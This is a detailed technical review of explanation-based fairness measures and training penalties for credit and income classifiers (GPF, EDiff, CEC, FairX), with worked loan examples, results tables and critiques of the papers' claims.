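A p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives an example in which the difference between two groups stays the same, but the p-value falls from 0.65 with 3 people per group to 0.000001 with 300. GPF has the same problem. When Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs, the scores of their unfair models fell as the number of pairs grew. They chose 100 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. An auditor with 10 pairs might pass a model that would fail with 100, while one with many thousands might fail a model over a trivial difference.

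High scores are also hard to interpret. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* points out that a p-value above 0.05 does not prove that there is no difference. Similarly, a GPF of 0.9 does not mean that a model is 90% fair or that it has a 90% chance of being fair. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the second reading as a common misinterpretation.

When there is no real difference between the groups, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.5. The fair models' p-values averaged close to 1 over ten runs, probably because the original split always puts the two members of a pair in different sets, while a random shuffle puts them in the same set about half the time. The original sets are therefore more evenly balanced than almost any shuffle. A difference between the groups has to outweigh this extra balance before the p-value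 comes near 0.05, so the test is lenient when the matches are good.

Poor matches have the opposite effect. In the small German Credit test set, many of the 100 pairs were not very similar. When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 records for partners instead, the average distance within pairs fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the same model's score rose from 0.525 to 0.708. They recommend searching at least 1,000 records. For smaller datasets, they suggest generating artificial partners. This gave more accurate scores on German Credit, but it means comparing real people with invented ones.

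Even a large dataset contains few perfect matches. If a man earning 60,000 dollars is matched with someone earning 55,000, SHAP will give them different income contributions even when the model treats income the same way for both. Popoola and Sheppard object more generally that when we compare different people, we can confuse legitimate differences between groups with discrimination.

A better score would be the average distance between partners' attributions, reported with a confidence interval. Its expected value would not change with the number of pairs, and an auditor could use it to say that one model's disparity was half of another's, which is not possible with GPF.

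### Two repairs for a trained model

To find out why a model fails, Wang and colleagues run the same test on each feature separately and flag those whose attributions differ significantly between the groups. On the Adult dataset, they flagged sex and relationship in all ten runs, and working hours and race in some runs.

The first repair is to delete the flagged features and retrain the model. This raised GPF to 1 or close to 1 on six of the nine datasets. It also reduced the statistical parity gap, often to below 0.10. Average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5%. Retraining took less than four seconds on average, but finding the features with SHAP took more than four minutes on most datasets.

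Deletion throws away everything a feature contributes, including legitimate information, and the retrained model may decide unrelated cases differently. The second repair keeps the existing model and adjusts it over 200 further steps. During these steps, the loss includes a penalty on the flagged features:

$$L' = L_{\text{pred}} + 15\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{flagged}}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial x_j^{(i)}}\right|$$

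The inner sum runs over the m people in the training data. The penalty is large when a small change in a flagged feature would change the prediction loss a lot, so the model learns to rely on that feature less. This repair also improved GPF, but it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average, more than twice as much as deletion did. The researchers chose the weight of 15 by trial. Much smaller weights did little to reduce the model's reliance on the flagged features, and much larger ones ruined its accuracy.

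The second repair is a short round of training with an explanation penalty, so the two approaches overlap. But in the repair, an audit first determines which features to penalise.

Wang and colleagues adapted the technique from Dimanov and colleagues, who used it in 2020 to push the attribution of the protected attribute close to zero and found that the model's outcomes were still unfair. Wang and colleagues respond by also penalising proxies for the protected attribute, but this helps only if the audit finds those proxies.

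### Moving the comparison into training

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, set out to train a fair model from the start. They could not use GPF itself as the penalty, because its p-value is a count of shuffles, which does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, and SHAP would have been too slow over 300 training rounds. They therefore replaced the p-value with a simple distance, and SHAP with the plain gradient:

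$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert \nabla_x f(x_1^{(i)}) - \nabla_x f(x_2^{(i)})\right\rVert_1$$

Before training starts, the computer pairs every person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group, which gives k pairs. In each round, it calculates the gradient of the model's output for both partners, adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients across features, and averages these sums over the pairs. If one partner's gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the other's is (0.4, 0.1), the distance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If every pair had this distance, the penalty would add 0.25 to the loss.

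The penalty is stricter than GPF in one respect. GPF compares the two sets of attributions as wholes, so it can miss a model in which income has a lower attribution for half the women than for their partners, and a correspondingly higher one for the other half. The penalty would detect this because it compares each woman with her partner.

But the plain gradient can also miss unequal treatment. Take the linear score 0.5 × income + 0.4 × male, where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women. Its gradient is (0.5, 0.4) for everyone, so the distance between partners' explanations is always zero, even though the model scores men 0.4 higher than women with the same income. With equal numbers of men and women, SHAP would reveal the problem by attributing +0.2 to sex for each man and −0.2 for each woman. Neural networks are not linear, and the gradient of a predicted probability varies with the score,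 so the penalty can still respond to sex in practice. However, a low penalty does not prove similar treatment, so checking the result with another explainer is essential.

Reducing the penalty requires calculating how the gradients change with the parameters, which takes a derivative of a derivative. For example, the model f(x) = θx² has one parameter, θ. Its gradient with respect to x is 2θx, so partners at x = 3 and x = 1 have gradients of 6θ and 2θ. If θ is positive, the distance between these gradients is 4θ. The derivative of that distance with respect to θ is 4, so reducing the penalty lowers θ.

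For a neural network, this procedure is called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as training a network of twice the depth. Ordinary training computes the network's output layer by layer, then runs a backward pass to compute the gradient. Double backpropagation treats that backward pass as extra layers and runs a second backward pass through the whole chain. Etmann counts the most computationally demanding operations and estimates that a deep network needs about two to two and a half times as many as in ordinary training, depending on the penalty.

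Wang and colleagues used ReLU networks, which are made of linear pieces. The gradient with respect to the input is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Training can change the gradient within a piece because it depends on the network's weights. Etmann argues that the jumps do little harm because averaging the penalty over many records smooths them out.

### Results on seven datasets

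Wang and colleagues compared models trained with the penalty to unconstrained models on six real datasets and one synthetic one. The real datasets included LSAT (law students and the bar exam), Default (credit card customers who may miss payments) and KDD (a large census dataset). Bank, Default and KDD had small gaps in their recorded outcomes, so the researchers resampled them until the gap exceeded 0.10. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the unconstrained model first.

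| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | GPF | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.1 → 84.0 | 0.013 → 0.747 | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| Bank (resampled) | 86.2 → 83.0 | 0.002 → 0.993 | 0.150 → 0.069 |
| COMPAS | 68.1 → 68.3 | 0.619 → 0.982 | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Default (resampled) | 79.7 → 79.5 | 0.000 → 0.938 | 0.126 → 0.058 |
| KDD (resampled) | 94.0 → 92.8 | 0.000 → 0.952 | 0.104 → 0.026 |
| LSAT | 89.9 → 89.5 | 0.422 → 0.808 | 0.201 → 0.063 |
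| Synthetic | 88.6 → 87.2 | 0.049 → 1.000 | 0.336 → 0.222 |
| Mean | 84.4 → 83.5 | 0.158 → 0.917 | 0.191 → 0.122 |

GPF rose on every dataset. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points on average, with a loss of 3.2 points on Bank and none on COMPAS. Training time roughly doubled, from 4.16 to 8.60 seconds. On COMPAS and LSAT, the unconstrained models were already far above the 0.05 threshold, so they would have passed without the penalty.

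The researchers trained on gradients but measured success with SHAP, which is the most convincing part of the result. A model that had only learned to produce matching gradients, like the linear score above, would have failed the SHAP test. The SHAP values for the protected attribute also fell to almost zero on all seven datasets.

Making explanations more alike does not guarantee more equal outcomes. On COMPAS, the statistical parity gap rose from 0.239 to 0.261 even as GPF approached 1. Most COMPAS features are strongly correlated with race, so a model can produce a large gap without using race.

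Wang and colleagues did not compare the penalty with their own repairs, reasoning that the repairs improve an existing model instead of building a fair one. The published figures still allow a comparison on four datasets where both studies started from unconstrained models with the same average accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost.

| Dataset | Delete flagged features | Adjust the trained model | Penalty during training |
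|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bank (resampled) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Default (resampled) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KDD (resampled) | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Deletion lowered performance by 0.3 points on average, and the training penalty lowered it by 1.4. Both brought GPF close to 1 on Bank, Default and KDD but did less well on Adult. On Default, the audit flagged only sex, so the repair only deleted the protected attribute.

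The comparison somewhat disadvantages the penalty, because the researchers used a weight of 0.5 throughout, and tuning it for each dataset might have reduced the loss of accuracy. Resampling also caused part of the bias in three of the four datasets. But the penalty achieved nothing here that an audit and an ordinary repair could not, and it usually reduced accuracy more. Its main practical advantage was speed, and an auditor could gain most of that speed by replacing SHAP with a gradient-based explainer.

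### How biased data and an uneven process combine

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than 5,000 dollars in savings. Men's savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 dollars, and women's between 0 and 8,000. The bank approves 50% of the men and 37.5% of the women, although it applies the same rule to everyone. It could approve half of each group by treating each woman as if she had 1,000 dollars more, but then a woman with 4,500 dollars would get a loan and a man with the same savings would not.

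Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. They first removed the bias from the data, using a method that re-encodes people's records to hide which group they belong to. For the synthetic dataset, they generated unbiased records instead. Models trained on these data with the explanation penalty had small statistical parity gaps, between 0.002 and 0.053. Models trained with the penalty on the original, biased data still had high GPF scores, but their gaps ranged from 0.004 on LSAT to 0.261 on COMPAS.

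The researchers got the low figure on LSAT by raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 2, and they do not report that model's accuracy. The model may have predicted that nearly every student would pass, as one of Balagopalan and colleagues' models did.

Next, the researchers deliberately made the process uneven by giving the penalty a negative weight, so that training rewarded different explanations for similar people. In one version, they randomly assigned each person to one of two groups with equal probability, so group membership was unrelated to anything else in the data. The resulting gaps ranged from 0.206 to 0.466.

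Wang and colleagues conclude that an uneven process affects outcomes more than biased data does. The experiments don't establish this, because the researchers decided how uneven to make the process. A weaker reward would probably have produced smaller gaps.

They make a better case that the two kinds of bias can cancel each other out. They trained logistic regressions on biased data and then set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. When the weight favoured the advantaged group, the parity gap widened. As they shifted it towards the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank, in some cases almost to zero, and then grew again in the other direction. GPF fell whichever group the weight favoured.

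Standard methods for equalising outcomes appear to exploit this cancellation. Wang and colleagues tried an outcome penalty, a training constraint and an adversary. All three reduced the statistical parity gap, but GPF stayed close to zero on most datasets. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the unconstrained models had passed the test, the process became unfair. The SHAP values for the protected attribute showed that the models now favoured the disadvantaged group, like the bank that adds 1,000 dollars to each woman's savings.

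### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

Wang and colleagues think developers should clean the data and make the process even, instead of using one bias to offset another. In their view, a model that reaches equal outcomes by favouring one group is still unfair, because both its data and its process are biased. Yang and Howe add that, in practice, people may see such a model as treating the groups differently and refuse to accept it.

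Legal tests for discrimination are often based on outcomes, however. Under US hiring guidelines from 1978, the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the bank in the example were an employer, its perfectly even rule would fail this test, because 37.5% is three quarters of 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some European courts use tests for indirect discrimination that resemble the statistical parity gap.

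Cleaning the data doesn't avoid the choice either. An encoding that hides sex completely must give men and women the same distribution of values. In the bank example, it could give a woman with 4,000 dollars in savings the same value as a man with 5,000. The model would then treat equal values equally and score well on GPF, but the bank would still approve women with less savings than men. The compensation would have moved from the model into the data, where an audit of the model would not find it.

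Whether that compensation is fair depends on how savings relate to repayment. If women earn less for the same work, a woman with 4,000 dollars saved may be as likely to repay as a man with 5,000, and adding 1,000 dollars to her savings would make the score more accurate. If she is a greater risk, the bank would have to justify the advantage on other grounds. GPF can't distinguish the two cases, because the auditor uses the recorded savings to decide which people are similar.

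## Penalising explanations that change with the protected attribute

Wang and colleagues pair each person with a similar real person, so an imperfect match can look like unequal treatment. Germino and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each person with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute. Their measure, Explanation Difference (EDiff), can be used as a diagnostic audit or as an explanation penalty.

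### Explanation Difference

To calculate EDiff for sex, an auditor makes two copies of every record, one marked male and one marked female, and leaves the other features alone. An explainer produces attributions for both copies. The auditor takes the absolute difference for each feature, averages it over all n people and adds up the features:

$$\mathrm{EDiff} = \sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j(x_i \mid \text{male}) - \phi_j(x_i \mid \text{female})\right|$$

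Here φ_j is the contribution of feature j, and the ideal EDiff is 0. The man and woman in the loan example are identical except for sex, so each can serve as the other's copy. Their EDiff is 1.8, the difference between their attributions.

EDiff also detects the unequal treatment that the plain-gradient penalty misses. For the linear score that gives men 0.4 points extra, EDiff is 0.4. With exact SHAP values, EDiff is at least the average change in score when the recorded sex changes, because each person's contributions add up to the score minus a constant. A model with an EDiff of zero therefore gives both copies of a person the same score. However, EDiff can be nonzero even when the scores are equal, as they are for the two applicants in the loan example.

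### The training loop

Germino and colleagues train a small neural network on the sum of three losses with equal weights:

$$L = L_{F1} + L_{SP} + L_{\mathrm{EDiff}}$$

The F1 loss replaces the usual prediction loss. F1 is twice the number of correct approvals, divided by the number of approvals plus the number of people who deserved approval. The bank with 200 applicants approved 104 people, including 86 of the 100 who would repay, so its F1 is 172/204, or 0.84, and its F1 loss is 0.16. The researchers make the count of approvals smooth by passing each predicted probability through a steep curve that moves it towards 0 or 1. At a steepness of 25, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.92.

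The parity loss is the statistical parity gap, which was 0.28 for this bank. The EDiff loss is the formula above, and computing it requires new attributions in every round of training.

The attributions come from FastSHAP, a method that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, developed to avoid a separate SHAP calculation for each person. They train a second neural network, the explainer, to output all of a person's contributions at once. Training it does not require any correct SHAP values. The computer picks a random subset of features and checks how much the model's expected score changes when it knows only those features. It then compares this change with the sum of the explainer's contributions for the same features:

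$$L_{FS} = \left(f(s) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in s}\phi_j\right)^2$$

If knowing a man's income and debt raises the expected score by 0.3, contributions of 0.9 and −0.6 fit exactly because they add up to 0.3. No list of contributions fits every subset, but the Shapley values give the best overall fit when the subsets are weighted correctly. On four tabular datasets, a trained explainer was at least 600 times faster than Kernel SHAP at the same accuracy.

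Jethani and colleagues explained finished models, whereas Germino and colleagues use the method on a model that is still being trained. In each round they update the explainer, use it to compute the EDiff loss, and then update the model. The explainer must fit a model that keeps changing, and its loss improved from its starting value on only five of the nine datasets. The researchers therefore measured the final EDiff with a new explainer that they fitted to the finished model.

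To save time, they compute the explainer's loss and the EDiff loss on a sample of the training data. The sample grows with each quarter of training, from 5% of the records to 10%, 20% and then 50%. On Adult, it grows from about 1,700 people to 17,000. They reason that a small sample is enough to learn the large patterns, while the finer differences that matter later require more data.

### How the penalty might reach the model

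A penalty can change a model only if small changes in the model's parameters change the penalty's value. The EDiff loss contains the explainer's outputs, and the explainer is a separate network with its own parameters. If the program holds the explainer fixed while it updates the model, the derivative of the EDiff loss with respect to the model's parameters is zero, so the penalty has no effect. The paper does not describe how the researchers dealt with this.

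One possible route is FastSHAP's optional correction, which spreads any gap between the model's output and the sum of the contributions equally over the features. The corrected contributions contain the model's score, so the derivative is no longer zero. However, the model affects the EDiff loss only through the difference between the two copies' scores, so training could change that difference but could not make the model weigh income more equally. In the loan example, the man has the higher contribution on two of the three features, so training with this correction would lower his score relative to the woman's, although the two scores already match.

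Another approach is to trace how the explainer's latest update depended on the model. This could carry information about individual features but would take more computation. Whether the EDiff loss equalises explanations or only scores depends on which approach, if any, the researchers used.

### Results on nine datasets

Germino and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. Three have two protected attributes each, which makes 12 tasks. The researchers repeated each task with ten random splits of the data. They compared their networks with a plain network trained on the F1 loss alone and with five methods that aim for fairer outcomes. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where 1 is best. It omits a version of the combined loss without the growing samples, which ranked almost the same as the version with them.

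| Method | F1 | Parity gap | EDiff | GPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 loss alone | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 | 4.72 |
| Altering features before training | 2.29 | 6.50 | 5.12 | 4.74 |
| Training under a fairness constraint | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 | 4.57 |
| Separate thresholds for each group | 7.75 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 5.38 |
| Training against an adversary | 6.08 | 6.43 | 7.45 | 6.77 |
| Relabelling the attribute in test data (xFAIR) | 5.60 | 6.13 | 5.47 | 4.47 |
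| EDiff loss alone | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 | 6.53 |
| All three losses, growing samples | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.15 | 4.15 |

The combined loss did fairly well on everything, as intended. But ranks do not show how much predictive performance the method lost, since a fall from second to fourth place could mean a drop of half a point or ten points.

Training with the EDiff loss alone produced the best EDiff, the worst F1 and nearly the worst GPF. A network that gives everyone almost the same score has tiny attributions, so its EDiff is low no matter how it reaches its decisions.

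The researchers also trained networks on every combination of the three losses. Among these eight networks, the one trained on the parity loss alone had an average EDiff rank of 2.23, compared with 3.82 for the one trained on the EDiff loss alone. The parity loss was therefore better at lowering EDiff, even though it contains no explanations. This result would be expected if the EDiff loss only weakly influenced the model. It probably had some influence, because adding it to the F1 loss improved the EDiff rank from 7.28 to 5.32, though different training settings could also account for part of that improvement.

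Adding the parity loss to the F1 and EDiff losses improved the average rank for the parity gap from 5.65 to 4.30 and the rank for EDiff from 5.32 to 4.62. The F1 rank worsened from 3.50 to 4.17.

Training one network on Adult took 0.09 seconds with the F1 loss alone, 5.51 seconds with all three losses and 0.90 seconds with the growing samples. Even with the growing samples, training with the penalty took ten times as long as training without it. That was still much faster than the method that trains under a fairness constraint, which took 27 seconds.

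The paper's most prominent claim is that its method offers the best trade-off 59% of the time. The researchers compared the methods' weighted scores on F1, the parity gap and EDiff, using every possible set of weights that add up to 1. Their method scored highest for 59% of the weightings, and altering the features came second with 17%. The comparison leaves out the plain network, which had the best F1 rank and would presumably have scored highest for many of the weightings that give F1 the most weight. The comparison also includes EDiff, which none of the rival methods is designed to reduce.

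### Deleting the protected attribute

A bank can achieve a perfect EDiff simply by deleting the sex column before training. The two copies of each applicant are then identical, so their explanations are too. Germino and colleagues do not include this remedy in their comparison. xFAIR comes closest, but its underlying model still takes the protected attribute as an input.

Deletion would have compared well, because no method could beat its EDiff and its F1 would probably have been close to the plain network's. When Wang and colleagues deleted only sex from the Default dataset, accuracy fell by just 0.2 points.

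However, EDiff can't detect proxies that remain after the protected attribute is deleted. Suppose every applicant's finances are worth 0.3 points and the bank approves any score above zero. Sex isn't an input to the model, but the model deducts 0.4 points from applicants listed as "wife" in the relationship column. If 60 of 100 women are wives, the bank rejects those 60 and approves everyone else. The parity gap is 0.60 and EDiff is 0.

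The parity loss partly solves this problem. It adds 0.60 to the total loss, and training can reduce that amount by shrinking the deduction for wives. If sex were still an input, training could instead add 0.2 points to every woman's score, raising the wives' scores to 0.1. This would also close the gap, but it would raise EDiff to 0.2. The combined loss is therefore lower when training removes the deduction than when it compensates for it.

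Germino and colleagues give a real example of such compensation. On the law student data, a network trained against an adversary had a parity gap of only 0.0003 but an EDiff of 0.43, because being male lowered a student's score. A network trained on the combined loss had a gap of 0.0027 and an EDiff of 0.03. These were the best and worst models from a single trial. Almost nine in ten students in this dataset pass the bar exam, so the gaps could also be this small because both models predicted a pass for nearly everyone.

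Deleting the protected attribute also rules out this kind of compensation. The best baseline for the combined loss would be a network trained on the F1 and parity losses without sex as an input, since those losses need group labels only during training. The study tests the two losses together, but only with the protected attribute as an input. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the EDiff loss adds anything to deletion and an outcome penalty.

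EDiff might pick up some proxies for sex, but only if the sex column stays in the data. By default, FastSHAP estimates the expected score using what the known features imply about the unknown ones. Knowing that an applicant is a woman makes it more likely that she is a wife, which lowers her expected score even if the model doesn't use sex. Jethani and colleagues say that such explanations reflect the information in a feature rather than the model's direct use of it. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard warn that SHAP can split the credit between a protected attribute and its proxies in ways that obscure the source of discrimination.

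### Finding proxies

To find proxies, an auditor needs a different test. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for any value or range of a feature in which one group is heavily concentrated. Correlations and other averages can miss these. For example, very few applicants attended an all-female college, so that feature is a weak predictor of sex overall, but it identifies the sex of those who did.

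Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, sets the threshold according to the size of the group. For a group that makes up half of applicants, a feature might count as a proxy if applicants with a particular value of it have a 95% chance of belonging to the group, which means that the value multiplies the odds of membership by 19. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, multiplying the odds by 19 raises the probability only to 37%, so the threshold should be 37%. A fixed threshold of 95% would miss most proxies for small minorities.

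Lenders usually remove a proxy once they find it, but Sharma adjusts its values so that they reveal the group less clearly. On synthetic and public data, models with the adjusted feature predicted better than models with the feature removed. However, the method examines one feature at a time, so it can miss a proxy formed by several features that look harmless individually. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender.

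Explanations can help with such combinations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the SHAP contributions alone. In the bank example, this model would learn that a deduction for relationship indicates a woman. But it would also succeed if the bank used only income, treated it the same way for everyone, and men earned more. The test shows that contributions differ between groups, but someone still has to judge whether that difference is justified.

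*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) extends the flip test by having the auditor change close proxies along with the protected attribute, so a wife's record would become a husband's. This exposes a model that deduces sex from the relationship column, but only if the auditor has listed that column as a proxy.

### Counterfactual Explanation Consistency

Popoola and Sheppard reject the simple flip because few real people match the profiles it creates. Changing an applicant's race but not their postcode, for example, ignores residential segregation. Their method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), compares real people, as Wang and colleagues do, but is more selective about what makes them similar.

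A domain expert first lists the "financial" features, which must reflect creditworthiness, be lawful to use and not be strong proxies for the protected attribute. The computer then matches each person with someone in the other group from the training data who has the same true outcome and the closest values on the listed features. The two people can differ on everything else. A woman labelled "wife" is therefore matched with a man who has similar finances but not that label, and if the model deducts points for "wife", their attributions will differ. CEC can detect this proxy even if the bank has deleted sex as a feature.

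The computer calculates Integrated Gradients for both people from the same reference point, which is the average of everyone who shares the first person's group and outcome. It scales each list of attributions, g and g̃, to a length of 1 and takes half the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{CEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2} - \frac{\tilde g}{\lVert \tilde g\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

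The score runs from 0, when the attributions are in the same proportions, to 1, when they are exactly opposed. The pair in the loan example scores 0.42. The penalty is the average of the squared scores. Popoola and Sheppard add it to the prediction loss and an equalized odds penalty, giving all three terms a weight of 1.

Because of scaling, CEC misses differences in the overall size of contributions. If every contribution to a woman's score is exactly half of her counterpart's, the proportions match and CEC is 0, even though their finances are the same. The equalized odds penalty would have to detect this difference.

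CEC can also be high when a model is fair. Suppose a model weights income and savings equally for everyone. If one person gets 3 points for income and 1 for savings, and the counterpart gets 2 for each, their CEC is 0.23 purely because their finances differ. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that imperfect matches raise CEC in this way, and their synthetic dataset suggests that the effect can be large. Only the financial features affected the outcomes in that dataset, and these were unrelated to group membership. An unconstrained network predicted the outcomes almost perfectly, yet its average CEC was 0.293, and the researchers classed 39% of people as victims of "hidden bias", meaning the same decision for different reasons. Training with the penalty lowered these figures only to 0.275 and 30%.

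### Results on credit and income data

The changes were much larger on real data. The table compares the unconstrained network with the CEC network on German Credit, Adult and US mortgage records from 2024, where the protected attribute was race. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

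| Dataset | F1 | AUC | Equalized odds gap | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.826 → 0.815 | 0.735 → 0.693 | 0.210 → 0.018 | 0.559 → 0.208 |
| Adult | 0.678 → 0.656 | 0.907 → 0.876 | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.478 → 0.083 |
| Mortgages | 0.989 → 0.968 | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.006 → 0.008 | 0.360 → 0.159 |

For the mortgage data, the paper's text gives a final CEC of 0.26 instead of 0.159. By either figure, the penalty reduced CEC, the measure it targeted, and lowered F1 slightly. None of the five methods for fairer outcomes lowered CEC much, and three raised it to about 0.6 on Adult.

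When Popoola and Sheppard trained a network on the German Credit dataset with only the prediction loss and the CEC penalty, it had an F1 of 0.8235 and an equalized odds gap of 0.0000. They infer that consistent reasoning "naturally promotes outcome equity", but a simpler explanation is that the network approved every applicant. About 70% of the customers in this dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give an F1 of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.8235 and a gap of zero.

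The full CEC network's F1 of 0.815 is also slightly below what approving everyone would achieve, and its statistical parity gap was only 0.009, so it may have approved nearly everyone too. Its AUC shows, however, that its scores still carried some information about risk. The researchers report that penalty weights above 1 pushed the model towards near-constant predictions.

The results on the Adult dataset are better evidence. Most people in it earn less than 50,000 dollars, so predicting a high income for everyone would give an F1 below 0.4. The CEC network scored 0.656 while halving the equalized odds gap.

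How it did so depends on the list of financial features. For Adult, the list contained capital gains, capital losses, working hours and occupation, but not education or marital status. Counterparts could therefore differ widely in education, and the easiest way to make their attributions agree is to give education less weight. The penalty would then act like gradually deleting every feature not on the list, whether or not it is a legitimate reason for a prediction. The lists are also debatable. The Adult list includes occupation, although many occupations are dominated by one sex, and the German Credit list includes age, although US lending law restricts its use.

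Popoola and Sheppard estimate that the penalty makes training three to five times slower. They did not compare it with deleting the protected attribute, or with training a network on the listed features alone, which would remove most of the same proxies without the extra training time. They report that in 20 comparisons no other model beat the CEC network on F1, equalized odds and CEC at once, but this follows largely from training on CEC, since a model with the lowest CEC can't be beaten on all three.

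## Penalising explanations that depend on the comparison group

In March 2026, two months before releasing CEC, Popoola and Sheppard had tried measuring one person from two reference points, whereas CEC compares two people from one. They call the earlier measure Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) and the training scheme built on it FairX. They want an applicant's explanation to stay the same whether the explainer compares her with typical men or typical women.

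FairX is new in its choice of what to compare. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard present it as the answer to a limitation of earlier measures, including GPF and EDiff, which they say researchers apply only after training. That isn't quite right, since Wang and colleagues and Germino and colleagues had both put such comparisons into the loss in 2025.

### Two reference points for each person

The computer sorts the training data by group and true outcome. For a bank's loan data, this gives men who repaid, women who repaid, men who defaulted and women who defaulted. The average record in each set is a reference point.

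Take a woman who repaid. The computer calculates Integrated Gradients for her twice, once from the average man who repaid and once from the average woman who repaid. Her own record stays fixed. It then divides each list of contributions by the sum of their absolute values and measures the distance between the two lists:

$$V(x) = \left\lVert \frac{g^{\text{men}}}{\lVert g^{\text{men}}\rVert_1} - \frac{g^{\text{women}}}{\lVert g^{\text{women}}\rVert_1} \right\rVert_2$$

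Here g^men and g^women are her contributions measured from the men's average and the women's average. The survey's version is slightly different because it scales each list to a length of 1 and uses the variance across groups. With two groups, though, both versions grow as the lists differ more.

FairX averages these distances separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, then adds the two averages, so that the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one. It uses this sum as the explanation penalty in its loss, alongside an equalized odds penalty.

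The network sees the data in small batches, and FairX updates each reference point with every batch by a moving average:

$$b \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma\,\hat b$$

The new batch's average is b̂, and γ sets how much weight it gets. With γ at 0.1, a reference income of 50,000 dollars and a batch average of 60,000 give a new reference income of 51,000. This gradual update stops a batch with only a few female defaulters from shifting their reference point too far. Updating the averages is still an odd choice, because the records don't change during training. The computer could calculate the exact averages once at the start, as Popoola and Sheppard later did for CEC.

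No gradient passes through the averages either, because training adjusts only the network's parameters, and these do not affect the average income of women who repaid. Training can lower the penalty only by changing how the network's score responds to the features. The penalty does affect the network, because Integrated Gradients is computed from the network's derivatives, whereas the effect of the EDiff loss on the model is uncertain.

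The main drawback is slower training. The researchers typically used 8 to 16 points along each path to approximate Integrated Gradients, which they estimate makes training take roughly 8 to 16 times as long. They based this estimate on operation counts, and hardware that processes the points in parallel could do better. Even 16 points is below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so the attributions used in training are fairly rough.

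### The linear case

A linear score shows what the penalty responds to. Suppose a bank's score is 0.8 × income + 0.5 × savings, with both features on a standard scale. Among people who repaid, men average 1.0 on income and 0.5 on savings, and women average 0.0 and 0.4. The averages differ by 1.0 for income and 0.1 for savings.

For a linear score, each contribution is the weight times the distance from the reference point. An applicant with an income of 2.0 and savings of 1.0 gets these contributions:

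| Measured from | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Average man who repaid | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Average woman who repaid | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Difference | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Leave out the scaling for now and square the distance, as the survey does for this case. The penalty is 0.80² + 0.05² = 0.6425. The applicant's own income and savings cancel out of the differences, so everyone who repaid has the same penalty:

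$$V = \sum_j w_j^2\,\left(b_j^{\text{men}} - b_j^{\text{women}}\right)^2$$

Halving the weight on income lowers the penalty to 0.1625, while halving the weight on savings instead lowers it only to 0.6406. In this form, the method discourages the use of features whose averages differ between groups but has little effect on the use of others.

This bank gets a large penalty even though it applies the same two weights to everyone and doesn't use sex. Only the explainer, not the bank, compares people with the average man or woman. In the CEC paper, Popoola and Sheppard derive the same quantity and call it a "spurious term" that "depends on group distribution differences rather than model discrimination". In that paper, the term is an error that arises when an auditor explains two people using different reference points. GCIG explains the same person using both reference points, so for a linear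 score this term is the entire penalty.

The penalty also responds to discrimination. If sex is an input, coded 1 for men and 0 for women, the group averages differ by 1, and a weight of 0.4 on sex adds 0.16 to the penalty. Proxies for sex also add to it. If 60% of the women who repaid and none of the men have the label "wife", deducting 0.4 points for that label adds 0.0576. GCIG can penalise this proxy without an expert's list of financial features, which CEC needs.

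GCIG also detects a model that weighs the same feature differently for men and women. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 for men and 0.3 for women, and both groups earn the same on average. If a man earns one unit more than the average, his income contributes 0.9 when he is compared with the average man, but only 0.6 when he is compared with the average woman, because being male then contributes the other 0.3.

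However, the penalty does little to discourage the use of rare proxies. If 2% of the women who repaid attended an all-female college, the averages for women and men who repaid differ by only 0.02. Deducting 2 points for attending one would get most of those women's applications rejected, but it adds just 0.0016 to the penalty.

### What the scaling changes

FairX scales the contributions before comparing them, so the formula above is only a guide. Without the scaling, a network could lower the penalty by shrinking every contribution, as it can with EDiff.

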